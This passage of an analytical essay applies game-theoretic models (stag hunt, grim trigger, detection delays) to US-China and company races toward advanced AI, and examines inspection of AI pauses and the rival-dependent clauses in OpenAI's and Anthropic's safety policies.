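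If the risk p is below 10 percent, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would still prefer mutual restraint. They might not prefer it if the loser also benefited from the technology. A commentary in Fortune (2026) calls the "AI race" a misnomer because a two-party race typically involves a prize that the two sides can't both enjoy. If coming second is worth 0 instead of −1, each side can expect 0.5(1 − p) − 9p when both race, which is positive if p is below about 5 percent. At such low risks, both governments prefer a race to mutual restraint, a situation called Deadlock.

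### How sure each side must be of the other

In the stag hunt, Ann's best choice depends on b, the probability she gives to Ben's restraint. If he restrains, she loses 10p − 1 by racing. If he races, she gains 1 − p by racing too. She should therefore restrain if b(10p − 1) ≥ (1 − b)(1 − p), which simplifies to:

**b ≥ (1 − p)/(9p)**

At 20 percent risk, she needs to be at least 44 percent sure that Ben will hold back. At 12 percent risk, she needs to be about 81 percent sure, because racing alone is then only slightly worse than mutual restraint, while holding back alone is still much worse than joining the race. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise treats restraint as rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

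One breach can destroy that confidence even if it brings the defector no advantage. Suppose Ann is 90 percent sure that Ben means to keep the agreement when her inspectors find an undeclared computing centre in his country. She thinks there was a 50 percent chance of finding one if he was racing in secret, and a 10 percent chance if he meant to keep the agreement, since an official might have been careless. Her confidence falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.05), or about 64 percent. She still holds back if the risk is 20 percent, but at 12 percent she starts to race, Ben responds by racing too, and each can now expect −1.08 instead of 0.

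Ann races because she is afraid that Ben will, not to punish him for the undeclared centre, which may have brought him no closer to superintelligence. Friendly players acted on the same fear in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of misperception. The agreement is most fragile when the risk is just high enough to make restraint worthwhile.

Fear of losing makes cooperation even more fragile. If losing were as bad as a catastrophe (−9), the game would still switch at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. But at a 20 percent risk, Ann would have to be 80 percent sure that Ben would cooperate, instead of 44 percent.

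A Lowy Institute commentary describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the risk is high but fear the other's victory more. It argues that it is rational to ignore the risk, since everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. This doesn't follow, because the winner also dies in a global catastrophe. With the original payoffs and a 50 percent risk, racing against a restrained rival is worth −4, and racing makes sense only if a government is at least 89 percent sure its rival will race. Two governments could become that suspicious of each other, but mistrust would then be causing the race, and better information about each other could stop it.

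### The case that restraint is rational

Katzke and Futerman start by assuming, as people who want the United States to race for superintelligence do, that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that a race would then risk war with rivals who feel threatened, loss of control over AI, and a concentration of power at home that could end liberal democracy. Gaining an advantage over every other military and AI system would probably require very rapid progress, which would leave developers the least time to work out how to control their systems.

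They give mutual restraint a payoff of 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraining alone 0. (Their table matches their description only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) With these payoffs, a government does better by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance, about 11 percent, that its rival will too. They conclude that even very imperfect verification could make cooperation possible, and that the danger of a race may be enough to enforce it.

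Another example in the same paper suggests that a country would need much more confidence in its rival to hold back. In this example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers equally disastrous, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be at least 90 percent sure that China would also hold back. If the danger of war and other risks raised the total danger of building from 10 to 40 percent, it would still have to be at least 60 percent sure.

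The payoff table and the example differ in how much a government loses if it shows restraint while its rival races. In the table it is only 1 point worse off than if both had raced, whereas in the example it suffers the worst possible outcome. The example better fits the assumption of a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman make a good case that racing is dangerous, but on their own assumptions an agreement would need stronger assurance than they suggest.

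Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a Prisoner's Dilemma and change one payoff at a time. They care mainly about the payoffs' order rather than their exact values.

| Step in the argument | Race alone (T) | Both restrain (R) | Both race (P) | Restrain alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A race brings catastrophic risks | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
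| Cooperation has further benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The final payoffs are those of the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, but with the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (T) and the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) swapped. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which a government should show restraint if it thinks there is at least a one-third chance that its rival will too.

The last step matters most, because without it a government that fully trusted its rival would at best be indifferent between racing and restraint. Adding it means restraint could be rational even if the winner did dominate and T went back to 4, although the government would then have to be 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify the higher payoff by citing joint safety research, common protection against misuse and a lower risk of war. But rivals who merely refrain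 from racing don't receive all these benefits, which depend on an agreement that already works.

They could have reached a stag hunt more directly. Their arguments about catastrophe lower only the payoff for mutual racing, but a country that races alone could also lose control of its system. If they had lowered the payoff for racing alone (T) for that reason, restraint could have become the better response to a rival's restraint, even without extra benefits from cooperation.

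They also warn that racing can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, since a country that races may convince its rival that it must race too. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI was under way, citing low government investment and the movement of researchers between leading laboratories and countries. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) describes both the United States and China as competing for a decisive advantage. It quotes David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, as saying of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". A government that believes it can neither trust its rival nor verify what it does will race even if it accepts that the payoffs are those of a stag hunt.

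Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. But a state can choose only its own restraint, and whether that choice is rational depends on its payoffs and on what it expects the other to do. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a commentary on a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, claims only that racing isn't always the dominant strategy and that under certain conditions a moratorium serves a country's own interests.

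### Two RAND models of the race

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a bleaker result by leaving shared catastrophe out of its analysis until the end. Its first model is a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both countries to sabotage each other.

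Root then adds "wonder weapons" (destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might make possible), then repeated play and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition more intense and less stable. Finally, Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and the spread of dangerous technology. These risks could give both countries a reason to cooperate on preventing proliferation.

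If one side might acquire a weapon that ends the other's ability to respond, each new round brings another chance of defeat. Repetition can then lower the value of cooperating, as in the earlier illustration with W = 100.

Abraham and colleagues, also at RAND, find that repetition can help. In their model, restraint means developing AGI more carefully rather than not building it. One of two countries is certain to develop AGI. The country that finishes first receives A, the other receives B, and both lose c if either neglects safety to go faster. A country that stays careful while its rival speeds up has a chance x, less than one-half, of finishing first.

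Speeding up against a careful rival therefore raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x. Its expected gain, before the cost c, is:

**g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)**

If g is greater than c, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If c is greater, it is a stag hunt, and a country should stay careful if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is at least g/c. Suppose A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2, so that g is 1.8. If c is 1, both countries speed up. If c is 3, each can stay careful if it is at least 60 percent sure that the other will too.

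Even if AGI were enormously valuable, countries could have little reason to race if the second country to build it also got most of the benefits, or if neglecting safety saved hardly any time.

In the repeated version, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose they earn the same from ordinary AI in the meantime whatever they do, and that both follow grim trigger. A defector gains g only if AGI arrives in that same round, before its rival also speeds up. But from then on both neglect safety, so both are certain to pay c when AGI does arrive. The threat works if:

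**(chance that AGI arrives in a given round) × g < c**

If g is 1.8 and c is 1, a single round would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but repetition can sustain caution if the chance of arrival is below about 56 percent per round. Each country must also notice the other's defection in time to respond.

Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of arrival constant, although they note that it might rise as research advances. If both countries could foresee the round in which the chance would pass 56 percent, each would expect the other to defect in that round, and cooperation could unravel as it does in a game with a known last round.

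### When leaders see the game differently

All these results are less secure if the two governments disagree about the danger, because one optimistic government can be enough to make both race. Suppose that, in the first model, Ann puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and Ben puts it at 5 percent. Ben expects to gain 0.5 by racing alone, so he races no matter how much he trusts Ann. If Ann knows this, she races too, even though she expects −1.8 from doing so.

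Chan (2026) reports in *China is scared of AI* that American AI leaders fear AI systems will soon improve themselves beyond human control, while Chinese companies and policymakers tend to think that moment is a long way off, partly because they have less computing power. The policymakers worry more about deepfakes, politically unwelcome answers and people's dependence on chatbots. They see little reason to slow down now, while Chinese companies are still trying to catch up. But Chan sees limited signs that Beijing is taking large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks more seriously, and a government that thinks a danger is distant may change its mind as the danger gets closer.

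Restraint may also be worth less to the country that is behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. If such an agreement were worth −0.5 to Ben instead of 0, he would race at any risk below 15 percent. At 20 percent risk, he would hold back only if he were at least about 62 percent sure that Ann would too, while she would need to be only 44 percent sure of the same about him.

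Leaders can also disagree about the value of victory, so even those who agree about the chance of catastrophe could face different payoffs from defecting. Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", according to the Associated Press. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme view in the other direction when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind, according to Katzke and Futerman.

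A government might also trust its own engineers more than its rival's. If Ann thinks her system would have a 5 percent chance of escaping control and Ben's a 30 percent chance, she has two reasons to race. She expects to gain 0.5 if he holds back, and she is even more afraid of letting him finish first. Ben may think his own system is the safer one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that controlling one's own AI would remove only one of several dangers, since it wouldn't rule out a preventive war or stop people from misusing the system.

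Leaders also don't necessarily share their country's interests. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power at home as a drawback of racing. It would harm most citizens, but the few people in charge of a successful project might welcome it.

One country racing alone may be safer than two racing each other, because it can take its time. Suppose the risk is 8 percent if one country builds alone and 20 percent if both build. Racing alone is then worth 0.2, so it is tempting again. But if Ben races, Ann does slightly better by holding back (−1.64) than by racing too (−1.8). This is the game of Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it won't give way. Abraham and colleagues consider Chicken unrealistic for AGI, but they assume the shared cost is the same whether one country speeds up or both do.

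Progress in AI safety could also weaken an agreement. If new methods reduced the risk from 20 to 8 percent in every case, the stag hunt would turn back into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two governments that had been restraining themselves, each with a payoff of 0, would now both be tempted to race. If both did, each would have an expected payoff of −0.72.

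## Detection and response time in agreements to slow AI

A government that is tempted to break an AI agreement has to consider how soon its rival would find out. Suppose Ben learns of Ann's defection only after k rounds, because it doesn't visibly affect his own payoffs at first. Ann then receives T in each of those k rounds and P in every later one. As in Fearon's model, the whole delay works like one long round, so δ^k takes the place of δ in the grim-trigger condition:

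**δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**

With the standard payoffs, δ^k must be at least 1/2.

| Rounds before Ben finds out (k) | Lowest δ that deters Ann |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

If δ is 0.9, Ben can deter her as long as he finds out within six rounds.

Inspectors can't usually promise to find a violation by a certain date. If they have a fixed chance d of catching a defection in each round, they can deter it when d ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/[δ(R − P)]. Here δ is the weight a government gives the next round relative to the current one, and T, R and P are its payoffs per round from undetected defection, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. At δ = 0.9, a one in nine chance per round is enough if T − R equals R − P. Even poor inspectors can deter a patient government, because it puts a high value on the future cooperation it would lose if caught.

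Both formulas assume that retaliation hurts the defector as much per round when it starts late as when it starts early. In a race to advanced AI, retaliation might come too late to have any effect. If Ann's defection became decisive after six rounds, inspectors with a one in nine chance of detecting it each round would catch it in time in only about half of cases. She might then defect no matter how patient she was.

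### How long companies can hide their progress

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study detection delays in a model of two AI companies. Each company can advance at any speed up to a maximum and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. The companies are "pacing" if they advance exactly as fast as safety research, which involves no risk, and "racing" if both advance at full speed.

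Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's own full-speed progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 percent a year, and its rival's full-speed progress lowers them at a rate of 40 percent a year. Suppose also that safety research moves at half of full speed, and that when the companies are ahead of safety research, the risk of disaster is the same however far ahead they are.

| Yearly risk of disaster when racing | Outcome, starting level with safety research |
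|---|---|
| Below 5% | The companies can't sustain pacing. |
| 5% to 25% | Both pacing and racing are equilibria. |
| Above 25% | Pacing is an equilibrium, but permanent racing is not. |

The lower limit is 5 percent because racing together raises each company's annual profit growth from 5 to 10 percent, and a smaller risk isn't enough to cancel that gain. The upper limit is 25 percent because a company that slows to the speed of safety research gives up 25 percentage points of growth. If the risk is higher, a company in front will slow down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, since this removes the danger until the rival catches up.

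In general, the limits are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Faster safety research makes pacing easier because a company gives up less growth by waiting for it. If safety research moved at 90 percent of full speed, the limits in the example would fall to 1 and 5 percent. But companies that are far ahead of safety research may not find it worth waiting, so an agreement to pace may have to begin before the gap gets too large.

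Between the two limits, pacing can be sustained by grim trigger, in which both companies pace until one speeds up and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the risk never exceeds the upper limit, grim trigger works whenever pacing is worth at least as much to each company as mutual racing. If the yearly risk is 10 percent and companies discount the future at 15 percent a year, pacing is worth 10 times a company's current yearly profits and mutual racing about 6.7 times. Because each company sees the other's speed immediately, a defector gains nothing before its rival responds, unlike in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

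Real companies use new AI models internally before they release them. In a later version of the model, each advance stays secret for a fixed time, then becomes public and starts to earn money. A company that races in secret can build a lead that its rival can never close, because neither can go faster than full speed. The table applies the model's formula to the same example. Values are multiples of yearly profits when the first secret advance becomes public.

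| Time before progress becomes public | Value of racing in secret | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 10 |
| 1 year | 8.0 | 10 |
| 2 years | 9.5 | 10 |
| 3 years | 11.0 | 10 |

If the yearly risk is 10 percent, pacing survives as long as the delay is no longer than about 2.4 years. This limit depends heavily on the risk. At 6 percent, the longest safe delay would be about six months. Below 5 percent, even immediate disclosure wouldn't be enough, and above 25 percent the companies could sustain pacing however long the delay.

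Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by admitting "embedded evaluators", outside experts who track their progress on unreleased models. Some companies have recently promised to do this. An evaluator who reported every month would limit a secret lead to about a month's progress, if the company showed them everything.

The companies in this model care only about profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also cared about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. They think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but a government that falls behind risks more than lower profits. In the model, a company that falls behind can always race in response, so no defection removes its ability to retaliate.

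### Why faster detection can first make things worse

Trust can matter as much as the speed of detection and response. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can each stop developing a dangerous technology but can't restart. The risk of disaster comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so the danger ends once both have stopped. When the risk is high enough, each company wants to stop if its rival will too, much as in a stag hunt.

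If each company knows that the other is rational and will immediately see it stop, neither develops the technology past the point where the risk outweighs the advantage of getting ahead of a stopped rival. A company can safely stop there because it knows that the other will see this and stop too. If the news arrives late, the company that stops first loses ground while its rival keeps racing, and the risk of disaster continues. If the delay is long enough, both companies may race forever. With a shorter delay, they always stop eventually, but each prefers to stop second, so they may go somewhat too far before stopping.

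The companies may also doubt each other's rationality. In the paper's version with doubt, each company might be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. The results fall into three levels of trust:

- **Low trust:** Neither company ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- **Medium trust:** Rational companies might all stop at once, but they might also race forever.
- **High trust:** A company may be willing to stop first, and the chance that two rational companies race forever falls quickly as trust rises.

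In the main numerical example, a disaster comes after one period of racing on average, and companies discount the future at 10 percent per period. If news that a rival has stopped takes two periods on average to arrive, trust is low when each company sees less than about a 9 percent chance that the other is rational, and high when it sees more than about 17 percent. At 50 percent, the chance that two rational companies race forever is at most about 4 percent. The thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous that even a small chance of stopping it is valuable.

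Suppose each company thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. The next table shows the value of different plans as multiples of current profits per period. Racing forever is worth 1.18 whatever the delay.

| Average delay before news of a stop | Stop together on an agreed date | Race until news that the rival has stopped | Stop first and hope the rival follows |
|---|---|---|---|
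| 3 periods | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 |
| 1 period | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| Half a period | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 |

When news that a rival has stopped takes three periods to arrive, each company does best by stopping on the agreed date if it expects a rational rival to do the same. If it waited for proof, it would keep racing for too long after the rival had stopped. When the news takes only one period, a company loses less by waiting, so each would rather let the other stop first. If both wait, neither stops, and the agreement fails because detection became faster.

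When news of a stop takes half a period to arrive, stopping first becomes slightly better than racing forever, because a rational rival would soon see it and follow. This makes cooperation possible again, but not certain. Even with immediate news, the chance that two rational companies with this little trust never stop could be as high as about 30 percent under the mathematical bound.

An AI pause would be easier to reverse than the decision to stop in this model. Fudenberg and Koh note that if companies could start again, each could threaten to resume racing, which might persuade both to stop earlier. Their warning about faster detection therefore applies most directly to steps that are hard to undo, such as destroying chips. Their other model, in which a shorter delay never makes pacing harder, fits a reversible pause better.

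### How growing computing power shortens the response window

Countries that pause AI development may keep adding chips to serve customers. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that this can undermine an agreement even if nobody breaks it. The paper's test case is Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under this plan, the United States and China would pause AI development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040.

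In Gan's model, one country is six months behind the other when the pause begins. The follower can catch up by doing its own research or by copying the leader, and copying provides 81 percent of its initial progress. If the follower broke the agreement immediately and the leader stayed paused, it would need 12 months to close the six-month gap, because there would be less left to copy as it got closer.

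Both countries' computing power doubles every six months during the pause. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and catches up faster, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed. A programme that started a year into the pause would need 8.6 months to catch up, and one that started after two years would need 5.74. Inspectors who took ten months to find a programme would be soon enough if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year later.

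Detecting a violation is only part of responding to it. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify nuclear arms cuts, which distinguished collecting information from both judging whether a violation mattered and having countermeasures ready in time. A government that needs two months to restart its laboratories has two months less to detect a breach than one that can restart them immediately.

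### How much inspection deters a breakout

Gan gives each country the following payoffs:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Break out without a response in time (T) | 3.2 |
| Both pause (R) | 2.5 |
| Both race (P) | 1.0 |
| Pause while the other breaks out (S) | 0.6 |

These payoffs come from assumptions about what governments value. Survival is worth 1 and control over the future is worth 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks out successfully. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff and advancing subtracts 0.8. If both pause, each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

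If inspectors catch a breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both receive P. If they don't, the defector receives T. A country therefore has no reason to break out as long as:

**chance of timely detection ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**

The right-hand side is the same as in the grim-trigger condition and equals 0.7/2.2 here, or about 32 percent. Both conditions compare what a defector gains with what it would lose if the other side responded. The grim-trigger condition discounts that loss because it comes later, while in this one the loss is uncertain because inspectors may not find the breakout in time.

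A 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter the government in the example, but if it broke out anyway, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. This is a serious weakness if leaders can misjudge their chances or value victory more than their rivals realise. If the government thought an unanswered breakout was worth 5 instead of 3.2, it would break out unless the chance of timely detection was at least 62 percent.

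Better inspection would help, but each country must be willing to pay for it. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing. Inspectors who take 18 months on average to find a violation also cost each country 1.5, and faster inspection costs more. As the response window shrinks, the countries need faster inspection to keep deterring each other.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Slowest average detection time that deters (months) | Value of pausing, after inspection costs |
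|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

The average time inspectors take to find a violation can be longer than the response window, because they might find one early by chance. Racing is worth 1.0, so pausing stops being worth the cost of inspection after month 18.9, but Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years.

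Even the highest level of inspection the countries were willing to pay for would not protect them well. If inspectors took an average of 18 months to detect a breakout, they would fail to detect about half of all breakouts within the first 12 months.

The date depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which a pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
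| Inspection costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting a programme takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equally good safety research during the pause | 25.5 |

Agreements between more equal rivals are harder to sustain. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. No pause could then hold at the original inspection cost, but one could at least begin if inspection cost half as much. When two countries are exactly level, any secret progress puts the defector ahead. An agreement between them is possible only if a small lead isn't enough to win.

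Gan treats the growth of computing power as given, but an agreement could also limit that growth. If neither country could add chips, the follower's catch-up time would stop falling. A chip limit would have economic costs that the model leaves out, but it could do more to sustain a long pause than a promise to speed up inspections every year.

### What Gan's model leaves uncertain

The payoffs and inspection costs are illustrative, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader breaks out. If growing computing power shortened that window too, and 12 months of full-speed progress made the leader's breakout decisive, the pause could hold only until month 12.4.

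The conclusion also depends on what it takes to win. In Gan's calibration, a follower that broke out at the start of a 36-month pause would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower would slow down once it was ahead because it would have nobody to copy, and its own research would run at only about 13 percent of the leader's full-speed pace at the same level of capability. The breakout would be decisive only if the follower could use its temporary lead to win before the leader recovered. Fearon's doubts about how quickly a state could turn better AI into military power apply here too.

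A very high risk of catastrophe can make an agreement to pause AI harder to enforce. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race from the beginning of the pause. At that risk, the leading country would rather stay paused than respond to the other country breaking the agreement by racing too, so its threat to restart isn't credible. After about six months, safety research has reduced the danger enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4.

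The model also assumes that every finding is public and true. A false alarm could restart a race between countries that had both kept their word, as misreadings did in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. But repeated renewals might make cooperation easier, because the countries would have more to lose. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium in Gan's game even when a pause is possible, so good inspection can't guarantee cooperation. All three of these papers are recent preprints, and other researchers have had little time to check them.

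### Inspecting AI without exposing too much

The cost of inspection in Gan's model covers only resources such as staff and equipment, but states may also fear inspection itself. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that it threatens the state's security. They consider this trade-off the main obstacle to arms control. In their appendix, they report that their main results hold even when both sides can arm.

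Information from inspections can be dangerous even if the inspectors report honestly. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a summary of a seminar by Jane Vaynman, explains that this information may reveal other military capabilities or help a rival choose targets. Soviet leaders had a related fear of inspectors during the test-ban talks but later accepted inspections under the INF Treaty, so the problem can sometimes be solved.

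Even a moderate security cost could prevent an AI agreement. In Gan's example, neither country would accept a pause at any date if the total cost of inspection rose by about 75 percent. If governments' fear of exposure added that much, they would reject the agreement however reliable the inspectors were.

Inspection could also shorten the response window it was meant to protect. If inspectors from the follower country learned the leader's research methods, their government could use those methods in a secret programme. Gan calculates that halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Leaks would speed up copying and shorten the catch-up time.

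Plan A combines several forms of verification, which would reveal different things:

- **Declaring and counting chips** would show how much computing power a country has and where it is, but not what the chips are doing. The locations could help a rival plan sabotage.
- **Auditing data centres** and allowing training only in audited ones would provide better evidence of compliance, but auditors might see commercial or military work.
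- **Making research transparent** would make secret methods harder to hide, but it would also help followers copy the leader.

Since a secret programme could use ordinary data centres, inspectors may have to check many legitimate businesses to find it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the wider problem that governments want to restrict military technology without giving up its civilian uses.

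In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how AI chips are used while trying to keep models and data confidential. The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would later have to show inspectors that a permitted training run had produced it. This would work only if both governments trusted the chips and neither had a large hidden supply of other chips.

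Embedded evaluators would see more than a chip could record, including new ideas that made training more efficient. This would help them detect a small secret programme, but it would also make them a greater security risk. A company might accept an independent evaluator from its own country, but the American and Chinese governments would each have reason to suspect one sent by the other. The two governments might have to rely on a third party that could report a violation without revealing how the model worked.

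Coe and Vaynman's objection is therefore strongest for agreements that depend on finding a secret training run within a few months, since these need the most intrusive inspection. Limits on the total number of chips are easier to check from outside the research programme. If these limits also slowed the growth of computing power, each country could accept less intrusive inspections because it would have more time to respond to what inspectors found.

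## Promises of AI restraint that depend on rivals

The United States and China have not agreed to any limit on how capable an AI system may become, so the nearest thing to reciprocal restraint in AI is a group of promises by companies. Some of these promises depend on what the companies' rivals do.

### OpenAI's clause on unsafe rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on which safeguards dangerous models need. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* stated that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune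 (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

A single release can set off the clause, but the response is milder than grim trigger. OpenAI may loosen its safeguards but doesn't have to, and it must keep them stronger than the rival's. Suppose we score safeguards from 0 to 10, four companies are at 8, and one of them releases a model at 3. If the other three have the same clause, each may drop to just above 3. None may go lower unless another release has even weaker safeguards.

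The protection provided by the condition about overall risk depends on the kind of danger. If criminals would use whichever unguarded model they could find, a second one might add little risk. But if the danger is that a system will act in ways its makers never intended, each release is a separate chance of disaster. If that chance is 2 percent per system, five releases carry a risk of about 9.6 percent, although each company could say that it had added no more than two points.

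The clause also does little to punish the company that released the unsafe system. When OpenAI loosens its safeguards, the defector loses some of its commercial advantage, but everyone bears the added risk. Oye's prisoners had the same problem when they could punish a confession only by confessing themselves. The clause does more to protect OpenAI from falling behind a careless rival than to discourage carelessness.

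### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic had made a firmer promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the change the policy's most significant update yet.

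Anthropic argues in its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (effective July 2026), that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

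An appendix lists three commitments that depend on competitors. Two apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What would release it |
|---|---|---|
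| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | Losing its significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors at or near this level can make such an argument | To match or exceed their safety, delaying as needed | One such competitor that can't make the argument |
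| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay | A much higher cost for Anthropic |

Anthropic's promise to delay while in the lead depends on its position, not on anyone's good behaviour. A company six months ahead can use some of that time for safety work, but every month of delay shortens the lead that the promise depends on. Even a careful rival could release Anthropic from the promise by catching up.

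Of the three commitments, the promise to match careful competitors is the closest to reciprocity and the easiest for a single company to undo. If five competitors each had an independent 90 percent chance of making a strong argument for safety, the chance that all five would succeed would be about 59 percent. Anthropic also needs strong evidence about each competitor, and it concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell whether a commitment applies. If it has no clear lead and even one relevant competitor is careless, none of the commitments requires it to delay, though it says it would still strongly consider a pause.

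Anthropic says it has not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful developers carry on. It changed its policy because it thought that situation likely enough to prepare for. So an expected defection was enough to weaken the promise, much as players who expect defection in the last round have less reason to cooperate in the round before.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that earlier versions had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. The author accepts that it had been easy to get a different impression and that Anthropic was responsible for that. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers consider the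 commitments broken, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. If rivals share that view, the change has made each company's promises of restraint less reassuring to the others, even promises it still intends to keep.

### Whether a conditional promise is better

Anthropic's conditional promise is easier to defend with game theory than its critics allow, at least if the AI companies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If Anthropic cooperates no matter what a rival does, the rival has no reason to reciprocate. If Anthropic cooperates only with companies that cooperate, a rival that keeps defecting soon gets only the payoff for mutual defection. A conditional promise can therefore give rivals a reason to be careful, which an unconditional promise can't.

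In a stag hunt, an unconditional promise may work better than a conditional one, because a rival that already prefers mutual restraint only needs to be confident that it won't be restraining itself alone. If every company waits for proof that the others are careful, all of them may stay careless, even though each would keep its promise to be careful if the others were. Anthropic tries to avoid this by promising to publish evidence of its own safety work first. That promise would help more if rivals could predict how Anthropic would act when it has incomplete information about their safety work.

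A single release by a competitor does not loosen every promise at once. Anthropic says that, regardless of what competitors do, it will maintain or improve its protections against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, and will keep publishing reports on its models' risks. It describes the goals in its roadmap for further safety work less firmly, as public targets rather than hard commitments. OpenAI's public admission of any adjustment would give customers and governments a chance to object. Laws such as California's SB 53 also continue to apply when a competitor behaves badly. The most demanding form of restraint, stopping work on a more capable model while others continue, remains conditional.

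### The pacing pledges of September 2026

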